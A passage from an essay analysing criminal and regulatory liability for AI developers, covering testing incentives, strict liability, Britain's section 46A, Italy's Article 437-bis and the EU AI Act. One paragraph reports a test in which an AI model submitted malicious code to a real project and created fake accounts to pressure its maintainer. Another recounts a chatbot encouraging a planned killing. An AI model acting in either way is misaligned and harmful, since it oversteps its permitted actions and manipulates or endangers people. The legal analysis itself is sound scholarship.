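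General awareness that some users are dangerous is a poor basis for treating a developer as a participant in their crimes, because the same rule would make every large communications company an accomplice to its customers' crimes. Such awareness is a better basis for a separate offence of failing to take precautions.

### The incentive not to test

If a developer can be guilty only when it knows that its model has a dangerous capability, it has a financial reason not to test for one. Suppose launching a model is worth $500 million, thorough tests cost $2 million, and the tests have a 5% chance of revealing a capability that would make the launch a crime. Testing would then cost the developer $27 million on average (2 + 0.05 × 500), while not testing would cost it nothing.

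The incentive not to test is weaker if recklessness is enough for guilt, because a developer that suspects a danger and launches without checking is already knowingly taking a risk. But a written test report is much better evidence than an unspoken suspicion, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against commissioning one. If negligence is enough, ignorance offers little protection, since prosecutors can rely on what the developer should have known. Many companies test their models anyway, because they care about safety, their reputation or the cost of a disaster. The law should at least not leave them worse off than competitors that don't test.

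One remedy is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The Supreme Court also requires deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, as Ochoa explains in discussing *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). In that case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI developer would do much the same if it gave outside evaluators a weakened version of its model and then relied on their reassuring report.

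But wilful blindness covers only people who avoid confirming something they are already fairly sure of. In the earlier example where 2% of new models were dangerous, even a positive test raised the chance to only 16%. A developer that skipped the test would have had no reason to believe there was a "high probability" of danger, so the doctrine would not cover it.

A duty to test applies to both. It makes failing to test an offence or a civil violation in itself, so nobody has to prove what the developer suspected. But the penalty has to be large. If the regulator catches half of the developers that skip the tests, the developer in the example would save money by skipping them unless the fine were more than $54 million (27 ÷ 0.5). The duty also needs a standard for the tests, because a developer with $500 million at stake would have a strong reason to test badly.

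Lawmakers could also protect developers that report what they find. The United States has done this for pilots since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator will generally not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. A similar rule for AI could stop prosecutors from using a promptly reported test result to prove that the developer was at fault before reporting it.

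Protection for reporting must not extend to what the developer does next. Otherwise, a developer could send the regulator an alarming report on the morning of the launch and publish the weights that afternoon. Even under a well-designed rule, the developer would still face losing its $500 million launch, which leniency cannot prevent. The protection would therefore work best alongside a duty to test and some testing by outsiders.

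### What a company knows

A large developer can also be ignorant by accident. Its biologists may know that a model gives good advice on viruses, its engineers may know that the safeguards are failing, and its sales team may know that a customer wants access without safeguards. If nobody puts these facts together, it is unclear whether the company knows it is about to do something dangerous.

English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the few people who direct a company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a branch of the supermarket chain overcharged for washing powder because its manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's own. This rule favours large companies, where directors are further from the daily work. Parliament has begun to widen it, starting with economic crimes in 2023,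 so that a senior manager's fault can also count.

American federal courts more readily hold companies responsible for their employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as required. The appeals court went as far as approving a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, partly because companies divide information among their staff.

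Adding together what different employees know makes sense for showing which facts a company knew. It makes less sense for showing recklessness, which involves a conscious choice to run a risk. If three employees each know one harmless-looking fact, no one has made that choice. A federal appeals court rejected the approach for a similar reason in a 2010 fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*

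A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring each developer to name an executive who must receive all serious test results and approve every release. One person would then have the facts, and a prosecutor could examine what that person decided. The rule would also need to punish employees who withheld results from the executive, or the company could keep the executive uninformed by leaving results out of reports.

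### Why the model's own conduct doesn't supply the intent

An AI model can do things that would be strong evidence of intent if a person did them. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute reported no harm.

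A similar difficulty arises when a chatbot encourages a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." He later entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. But the chatbot had no legal personality and no guilty mind, and the judge did not consider whether its maker was liable.

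Criminal law can hold a person responsible for a crime committed through an "innocent agent", such as a child, if the person has the intent that the agent lacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes the lawyer Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to treat AI programs as innocent agents, with the programmer or user as the real offender. This would cover someone who orders a model to attack a hospital, but not the developer of a model that starts an attack against instructions, because the doctrine requires the developer's own intent and doesn't accept the model's apparent intent as a substitute.

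In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the people behind AI by objective standards. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would have courts ask instead whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. They also want courts to presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that the law examines a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect. For example, people who fear prosecution for an honest mistake may stop speaking.

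This argument is persuasive for their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, where the developer usually risks having to pay money. It is less persuasive for crimes, because a court cannot imprison the program. The defendant would be an engineer or executive who could go to prison, so the reason for examining a human's actual state of mind applies again. Under a rule of reasonable care, a court would also convict that person for a lapse that would not even meet the Code's definition of criminal negligence.

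In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They suggest factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. These factors might help a court decide whether an attack was an accident or a deliberate operation, but they would not show what the developer knew. The important evidence of that would be whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before and how it responded.

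### Punishment without fault

A legislature could avoid all these difficulties by creating a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of fault. Krook proposes such offences for AI developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew or intended, and deliberate ignorance would be no defence. Supporters can add that nobody has to build frontier models, and that a company seeking large profits from a dangerous activity can reasonably be expected to accept strict rules.

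Courts already convict people of some public health offences without proof of knowledge or intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a food warehouse in Baltimore. He had known of the problem and left it to his staff, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew.

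The low fine makes the case easier to accept. Prison is harder to justify, because even a careful developer can be unlucky. In the example of 1,000 models, the test missed 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. A developer that ran the best available test and released one of those two models would be guilty of a strict liability offence, although nobody could say what it should have done differently. Husak argues that people deserve punishment only for wrongful and blameworthy conduct. If he is right, the developer's managers deserve none. Strict liability is less troubling in a claim for damages, which does not condemn anyone.

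The Model Penal Code allows strict liability but limits the punishment. Under section 2.05, which Open Casebook reprints, a conviction without proof of fault counts only as a violation, which is not a crime under the Code and is usually punished with a fine. Prosecutors who want a heavier sentence must prove at least negligence.

Canada has a compromise that would suit AI better. In *R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada held that for many public welfare offences the prosecution has to prove only the forbidden act. The defendant can then escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. In 1985 the court ruled that it was unconstitutional to imprison someone for an offence that allowed no such defence. An AI developer holds the test results, the security records and the emails about the launch, which makes it fairer to put the burden of proving care on the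 developer. Courts would still convict some careful developers that could not prove their care, which is a reason to limit the penalty to a fine on the company.

The choice of forbidden act also affects a developer's incentive to test its model. If merely having a dangerous model were the offence, a test might only show the developer that it was already guilty, so it would again have a reason not to test. If the offence were releasing the model, a developer that found the danger by testing could still avoid breaking the law.

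## AI offences complete before any harm, in Britain and Italy

In 2026 Britain and Italy each created an AI offence that is complete before any harm occurs. The British offence covers making, keeping or supplying a particular kind of tool, while the Italian one covers failing to take precautions. As with older laws on hacking programs and dangerous germs, both countries had to deal with the fact that criminals and honest people often need the same things.

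### Older laws on tools with lawful uses

Security engineers break into computers with the owners' permission, using many of the same programs as criminals, so a simple ban on hacking tools would make their work illegal. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, therefore asks countries to criminalise making or distributing a program only if it is "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and the person intends it to be used for such a crime. The article excludes authorised testing. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but thought this would make prosecutions too difficult. They also rejected covering every program that could help a criminal.

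Under Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, any program can qualify if its maker or supplier intends it for computer crime. The section also covers someone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for computer crime. This is harder on honest suppliers, because a company that sells a popular coding model surely believes that a few of its customers will use it for hacking. The company could reply that any particular customer is unlikely to do so. It also has some protection under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, because prosecutors are supposed to consider whether a program is widely sold through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful purposes, but that protection depends on how they use their discretion.

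German judges narrowed their own law instead. Section 202c of the German criminal code, added in 2007, punishes preparing to steal data by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit that crime. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the section from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and others, but only because it read the section so narrowly that they were not at risk. On its reading, someone must have developed or altered the program intending to commit such crimes, and that intention must be visible, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed at criminals. A program is not covered just because it would be very useful to a criminal. An engineer who obtains real malware to test a client's defences does not commit the offence either, because the engineer is not preparing a crime.

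The main offence in the American statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 175, carries up to life in prison and requires that the person have the germs or toxin "for use as a weapon". A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, requires no proof of that purpose. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. A laboratory can keep a small sample of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but a barrel of it in someone's garage would be hard to justify.

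An exception of this kind protects people from conviction better than from investigation. In 2004 federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who kept harmless bacteria for his exhibitions. A grand jury charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained about $256 worth of bacteria, but not with a weapons offence. It took him four years to get the case dismissed.

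These laws would do little about a developer whose general-purpose model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model's main purpose is lawful, so it would fall outside the Budapest Convention and the German code. Section 3A concerns only computer crime, and the American statute covers germs, toxins and equipment for spreading them, not advice.

The American test of peaceful justification is still the most promising to copy, because it does not depend on what the developer intends. A legislature could apply it to each dangerous capability instead of to the whole model. Millions of people have good reasons to use a chatbot, but few need it to explain how to make a virus more infectious. A developer could then keep selling the model if the developer removed that capability or blocked it for everyone except vetted scientists.

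### Britain's ban on child abuse image generators

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section forbids making or adapting a thing for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. It also forbids possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that purpose. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the section covers a downloadable model, a small file that modifies a model, and a website that sells access to one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

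Offenders usually take an ordinary image model and train it further, either on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the results. According to the government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creating abuse images with AI was already a crime, but possessing the altered model was not. Police who found a model but no images on a laptop therefore had no offence to charge that fitted the model itself.

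The factsheet also shows how much harm had already occurred. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before. It also found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Section 46A applies before a particular tool has done any harm, but Parliament had plenty of evidence of what people do with such tools.

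The words "made or adapted" also appear in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public. That Act covers articles made for injuring people, such as flick knives, and articles adapted for it, such as a deliberately broken bottle. It also covers any other article that the carrier intends to use to injure someone, such as a kitchen knife taken to a fight. Section 46A has no equivalent of this last category, so someone who keeps an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it does not commit the new possession offence, though they commit another crime as soon as they make such an image.

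Because of this omission, the offence does not cover most general-purpose models. Many image models could produce abuse images if someone removed their filters, but their developers made them for advertisements, illustrations and holiday cards. Careless training would not bring a model within the offence. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported that a public dataset used to train popular image models contained more than a thousand confirmed or suspected abuse images. A company that trained on it without knowing this would have been careless, but it would not have made its model to create abuse images.

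The government's factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no such exemption, and courts apply the Act, not the factsheet. A developer that removed its model's filters and advertised it to abusers would struggle to persuade a jury that it had made the model for an innocent purpose.

Some cases will be difficult even with these words. Suppose someone trains a small add-on file on forty ordinary photographs of a child, so that an image model can reproduce the child's face. A parent who wanted to make birthday cards and an abuser who wanted to make abuse images could produce identical files, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of the maker's intentions, such as messages to other offenders. If a stranger later downloaded the file, its legal status would still depend on what the maker had intended.

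### Defences and authorised testing

The Act partly protects that stranger with a defence for people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that what they possessed or supplied was an image generator. This defence does not cover making or adapting one, since people who build something for a purpose know what it is for. Another defence covers someone who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

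Defendants have to prove these defences. This makes possession close to a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. It resembles the Canadian rule for public welfare offences, but section 46A carries a much heavier stigma than most of those. Reversing the burden is easier to accept here than for a general-purpose model, because few people have an innocent reason to own a model built to create abuse images.

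Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the work of the intelligence agencies, and online safety work for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet companies that only transmit or store other people's files are protected separately. A site that hosts models for its users commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly after finding out. This is fair to a site with a million files, but it gives the site little reason to check what its users upload.

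The most direct way for a developer to check that its model cannot produce abuse images is to try to make one, but succeeding would be a crime. In November 2025 the government announced that it would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to carry out such tests. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do. An independent researcher without permission might still rely on the crime prevention defence, but would have to prove it after being charged.

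Section 46A did not take effect when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. It takes effect only on a date that ministers appoint, and the official text still marked it as prospective on 25 August 2026, along with the parallel offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Accounts that described the ban as in force by that summer were premature.

In December 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban on creating and supplying "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Since these tools do little else, such a ban can also depend on what a tool is designed to do.

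### Italy's offence of leaving out safeguards

Italy's new offence concerns missing AI safety measures and applies even if no one has built a tool for crime. In September 2025, Parliament passed an enabling law instructing the government to write offences of this kind. The Council of Ministers approved a draft in June 2026 and a final version in August. The Official Gazette published it as Legislative Decree 160/2026 on 15 September, and it took effect on 30 September. The decree adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, next to an older offence of deliberately removing or failing to install safeguards against workplace accidents.

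The new article applies to high-risk AI systems, which the EU AI Act defines mainly by their purpose. Its first paragraph makes it an offence for anyone who designs, trains, produces, markets or professionally uses such a system to omit necessary human oversight, or technical measures suitable for preventing malfunctions or tampering, if the omission causes a concrete danger. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyses the draft and the changes that the government announced in August.

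Suppose a company supplies an AI system that controls pressure in a city's gas network, and leaves out an automatic cut-off to save money. The system misreads a sensor, and the pressure rises towards the point where pipes burst, until an engineer happens to notice and closes a valve by hand. Nobody is hurt, but the company's managers could be guilty because the missing cut-off endangered people's lives. If the network had enough spare capacity to make an explosion impossible, they would not be guilty under this article, however careless they had been.

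A second paragraph covers people who alter how a high-risk system works, such as a hacker who interferes with the gas controls. The government's explanatory report calls this a closing provision, because without it someone who caused the same danger from outside might escape punishment. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) gives the penalties in the published decree.

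| Conduct | Danger to life or safety | Danger to the security of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out safety measures or human oversight | 1 to 5 years in prison | 2 to 8 years |
| Altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

Accounts differ on when the higher range applies. Rinaldini says that in the draft it covered dangers to public safety as well as to the security of the state, with public safety meaning the safety of people in general and not just of particular individuals. NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a shorter summary of the published decree, mention only the security of the state. The difference could matter a great deal in the gas example, which endangered the whole city but not the state.

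The alteration offence requires intent, but gross negligence can be enough for omissions. Intent in Italian law is wider than purpose in the Model Penal Code, because it can include someone who foresees a result and accepts it in order to get what they want. A manager who left out the cut-off after engineers warned that people might die could therefore have acted with intent, while one who never asked whether the system needed one might have been grossly negligent.

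The draft reduces the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, according to Rinaldini. This is a small reduction for someone who did not realise that they were endangering anybody, since a five-year sentence would still be between 40 and 50 months long.

Between June and August the government added a separate rule for professional users, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. Rinaldini reports that it covers users who intentionally fail to adopt human oversight. This seems sensible, since a hospital can decide whether a doctor checks the system's conclusions but usually can't repair the software. The word "intentionally" suggests that a hospital manager would not be guilty just for organising those checks badly, although the developer could still be guilty of gross negligence.

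### What a company could have to pay

The decree also makes companies liable by adding Article 25-vicies to Italy's 2001 law on corporate responsibility for crime. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable only if a senior manager or an employee committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or rushing a product to market would count. Hiring an outside supplier for the technical work does not automatically protect the company.

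Rinaldini points out that under the 2001 law a company can be liable even when nobody knows which person committed the crime. This could help prosecutors in cases involving large AI projects, where one team designs a system, another configures it and a third supervises it. A company can defend itself by showing that it adopted and followed a proper compliance programme, so records of who approved what become important evidence.

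The draft set the fine at 600 to 1,000 units. Under the 2001 law, a judge normally sets the value of a unit between about €258 and €1,549, depending partly on the company's means, so the fine would range from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. In the earlier example of a developer with a $500 million launch at stake, skipping the tests would be unprofitable only if the fine were more than $54 million, which is far above the largest Italian fine.

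A court can also suspend a company's licences, bar it from government contracts and subsidies, or forbid it to advertise. The government left out a complete ban on doing business because it considered that disproportionate. Losing public contracts could be worse than any of the fines for a company that sells mainly to hospitals and ministries, but it might barely affect a frontier developer with customers all over the world, whose managers would probably worry more about prison.

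### Whether the Italian offence covers a frontier model

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems, and a frontier model does not count as a high-risk system just because it is powerful. The high-risk category consists mainly of safety components in regulated products and of systems for listed uses. Rinaldini's examples of those uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Answering biology questions is not a listed use, even if some of the answers could help people make a weapon.

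A company can still turn a general-purpose model into part of a high-risk system, for example by building gas network controls on top of a chatbot model. Article 437-bis could then apply to the controls, and the company would be the obvious defendant. The model's developer could be harder to convict, particularly if it had told customers not to use the model for that purpose.

A system can also be high-risk under the AI Act without endangering life. An industrial company that uses AI to sort job applications may have a high-risk system, as Rinaldini notes, because a biased system could unfairly deny people work. But rejecting an applicant seems unlikely to create the danger that Article 437-bis requires. The offence applies only where a system is high-risk and also creates that danger, for example in power networks or medical devices.

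Extending the category to frontier models would not be enough, because the technical measures in the draft are those that prevent malfunctions or tampering. A model that gives a terrorist accurate advice on growing a virus has not been tampered with, and it has not malfunctioned, because it does the same for any student. A prosecutor might argue that this was a failure of human oversight because someone should have been watching the conversation, but that argument would be hard to sustain for a service with millions of users. The wording fits a misaligned model better, since most people would call it a malfunction if a model attacked a hospital's computers while carrying out a routine task.

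Article 437-bis therefore probably does not apply to a developer that finds a weapon-making capability in a general-purpose model and leaves the model poorly guarded. That developer may have duties under other parts of the AI Act, but breaching them is not an offence under Article 437-bis.

### Vague duties and missing standards

Italian lawyers raised concerns about the offence before the government had drafted it. Picotti (2025) objected in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* that the enabling law gave the government no clear criteria for the new crimes. Maiello (2025) doubted some of the ways the government might define them, and asked whether heavy use of AI in medicine could lead to more "defensive medicine", in which doctors choose treatments partly to protect themselves from legal trouble.

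The Italian draft set sentences of up to ten years for anyone who failed to adopt the safety measures "laid down" for high-risk systems and suitable for preventing malfunctions, but it did not list those measures. Written evidence published by the Camera dei Deputati (2026), the lower house of parliament, criticised the wording of the offence and questioned the protection given to companies that comply with the AI Act.

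European standards bodies were late in writing the detailed technical standards for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, partly for that reason. An Italian engineer could therefore face prosecution for leaving out a suitable measure before those bodies had finished describing which measures were suitable. An engineer who risks prison needs to know in advance what the law requires, whereas a company subject to a vague regulation can ask the regulator how to comply.

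The government replies mainly that the offence is narrow. According to Rinaldini, the government's explanatory report says the offence is meant to punish only violations that can really endanger interests of primary importance, not every breach of a regulatory duty. The accompanying legal analysis says the offence respects legality, precision and proportionality. The enabling law had also allowed offences based on ordinary negligence, so requiring gross negligence makes the final offence narrower than it could have been.

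These replies answer the complaint about severity better than the complaint about vagueness. Requiring concrete danger means that courts will convict fewer people, but engineers still won't know what they have to install. If two engineers leave out the same unspecified measure, one may go to prison because a sensor failed, while the other is never prosecuted.

The government took its gross negligence threshold from Italy's rules on medical liability, but medicine and AI are less comparable than they seem. The medical rules protect a doctor who followed recognised guidelines suited to the case, or good clinical practice where there are none. AI engineers have far fewer guidelines and established practices than doctors do, so a court would have less guidance when deciding whether an omission was a gross departure from good practice or a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

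Rinaldini generally approves of the narrow offence but worries about how judges will apply it. AI standards change quickly, and even careful operators struggle to predict how a complex system will behave. If courts treated every serious technical error as gross negligence, they would create strict liability in practice, contrary to the Italian constitution's principle that criminal responsibility is personal. She also warns that punishing every technical mistake could drive the most cautious companies out of the market and leave it to those less worried about the law.

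### An unused file and a near miss

The two offences become complete at very different distances from harm.

| | Britain's section 46A | Italy's Article 437-bis |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | An unused file on a laptop is enough | A dangerous situation must already exist |
| Danger | Abstract: the law presumes it from the type of tool | Concrete: the court must find it in the case |
| Fault | A criminal purpose behind the tool; people who merely possess or supply it can escape by proving that they had no cause to suspect this | Intent, or gross negligence for some omissions |
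| General-purpose models | Covered if someone makes or adapts one for abuse images | Covered, at most, as part of a high-risk system |

British police could act on the day they found the file, but Italian prosecutors have to wait until an omission has put someone in danger. Prosecutors will often learn of the danger from a near miss, such as the engineer closing the gas valve. The article covers design and training, but a system that is still in training and connected to nothing will rarely endanger anyone. The Italian offence may therefore mostly punish people after a near miss.

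Britain can presume danger because the tool covered by section 46A has hardly any good use, and an offender who has it only needs to type a request to use it. The same presumption would be unfair for a biology model that scored highly on a virology test, since most of its users would be students and researchers, and an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and some luck. A legislature could safely copy section 46A for models deliberately trained to design weapons, but there are probably few of these, and their makers are unlikely to publish a safety report.

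The Italian approach better fits the case of a careless developer, because it punishes a failure to take care and does not require a criminal purpose. To cover the developer with the weapon-capable model, Italy would have to extend the offence to frontier models and to measures against misuse, and specify those measures. Proving concrete danger would still be difficult. Rising pressure in a gas network is a warning sign, but a stolen or published model may show no sign of danger until someone uses it. The two sides would therefore again be arguing in court about uplift studies and how many people might try to misuse the model.

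## Precautionary regulation, which needs no proof of fault

A legislature can avoid most of that argument by regulating instead of relying on prosecution. It can set rules for a class of AI models because such models might do grave harm, and apply those rules to every developer of such models without showing that any developer has endangered anyone. The usual justification is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has several versions with very different requirements.

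### What the principle requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. If the same principle applied to AI, a minister could not refuse to act merely because nobody had proved that a model could cause an epidemic, but could still refuse because the proposed rules cost too much for the protection they offered.

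A stronger version of the precautionary principle, set out in 1998 in the Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. A developer whose model might help a novice make a biological weapon would have to show that releasing the model was safe. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could not release it.

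The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005). When regulators can describe a catastrophe but cannot say how likely it is, he argues, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein also wants them to consider the costs and to check whether regulation could cause a catastrophe of its own.

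Suppose that blocking a model could at worst delay a vaccine and cause 20,000 deaths, while releasing it could at worst lead to an epidemic that kills a million people. Maximin favours blocking it. But if the regulator knew that the vaccine delay had a one in ten chance and the epidemic one in a thousand, the expected deaths would be 2,000 from blocking and 1,000 from releasing, so releasing would look better. Maximin is therefore a rule for people who know almost nothing about the probabilities. AI regulators usually know a little, for example from uplift studies, and it is unclear how little they must know before Sunstein's version applies.

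### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A nuclear power station might have an accident, but without it a country may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people. If a regulator holds back a new medicine until it is certain to be safe, some patients die in the meantime. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

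Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly object in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that a "hard" precautionary principle would prohibit transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for the foreseeable future. The ban would apply even if it caused more harm than the AI.

In 2011, the legal scholar Noah Sachs defended the strong version of the precautionary principle as a starting presumption that a company can overcome with evidence. Many countries already regulate new medicines this way. The burden of proof falls on the company that wants to sell the medicine, and an agency that refuses permission does not have to prove that its refusal is safe. The principle therefore no longer forbids both approval and refusal, but patients can still die while waiting for a medicine to be approved.

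Another reply limits when the precautionary principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, makes sense if probabilities are unreliable, the bad outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. He adds that the threat must be realistic. The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI as a whole, because people could gain a lot from it, including new medicines. It is easier to meet for a narrow capability, since few people lose much if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious.

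The philosopher Daniel Steel asks regulators to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of a precaution as to the harms of the activity it restricts. If a speculative story that a model could help cause an epidemic is enough to block it, then an equally speculative story that blocking it could prevent the discovery of a vaccine is enough to forbid blocking it. Regulators must therefore demand better evidence on both sides until the principle yields a recommendation. This seems the best of the replies, because it keeps the principle usable while recognizing that precautions can also do harm.

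### How a precautionary rule differs from an offence

An aircraft manufacturer may not sell a new airliner for passenger flights until a regulator has certified it. The regulator does not have to show that the manufacturer had a culpable state of mind (mens rea), such as recklessness, that an accident is near (proximity), or that this particular design is dangerous.

Precautionary regulation needs no proof of fault, but it applies to every new airliner, including safe ones, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence of safety. Regulators can also reverse their decisions, for example by grounding a type of aircraft after two accidents and letting it fly again once engineers have found the fault. A criminal conviction is much harder to reverse, and a court can't fairly convict someone under a standard that a regulator tightened after the event.

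Fault can still matter when the state wants to impose a penalty. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of fault, but under Article 101 the European Commission may fine a developer for breaking them only if the developer did so intentionally or negligently. This is close to Duff and Marshall's distinction between deciding to regulate and deciding to punish.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

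Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most are uses of AI, and none is defined solely by what a model can do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the newest ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not market an ordinary system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

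Britain's section 46A covers only tools made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The European ban also covers a company that sells a popular image model without filtering its output. But the recitals, the official explanation at the start of the regulation, state that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities". The EU thus restricted the marketing of a capability without banning the capability itself. A similar rule for biology models would let a developer keep a weapon-capable model for research but not sell it without safeguards.

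Under the recitals, whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on the state of the art and partly on whether users could get round it without significantly modifying the system. The developer of a downloadable model would probably be in breach if users could turn the filter off with one line of code, but perhaps not if they had to retrain the model. The recitals also allow testing for compliance where national law permits it, so the EU has dealt with the problem that section 46A created for honest testers.

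The amendments delayed other parts of the Act. Duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies were still behind that month and had published only one of the standards. In Italy, an engineer can already go to prison under Article 437-bis over a high-risk system, more than a year before the EU's duties for such systems begin.

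The European Parliament, in its press release *AI Act* (2026), described the amendments as keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendments for this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She considers the Act overregulated, especially for high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Frontier models got no such delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Article 55 imposes four duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious and widespread harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; and protect the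 model and its hardware from theft and attack. The developer with a weapon-capable model and poor security would probably be in breach of the last duty, and regulators would not need to prove that anyone wanted to steal the model.

That developer may fall outside the AI Act if it keeps the model to itself. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. If a developer only uses a model inside its own offices in California, European officials would have trouble regulating it, even if the main danger were that the model might misbehave there.

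Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The code addresses the worry that a company's knowledge may be scattered among its staff. Companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and information to do the job.

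The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, well above the $54 million needed to make skipping tests unprofitable in the earlier example. But that example assumed that the regulator caught half of the offenders, and the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

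### Why a computing threshold resembles a drink-driving limit

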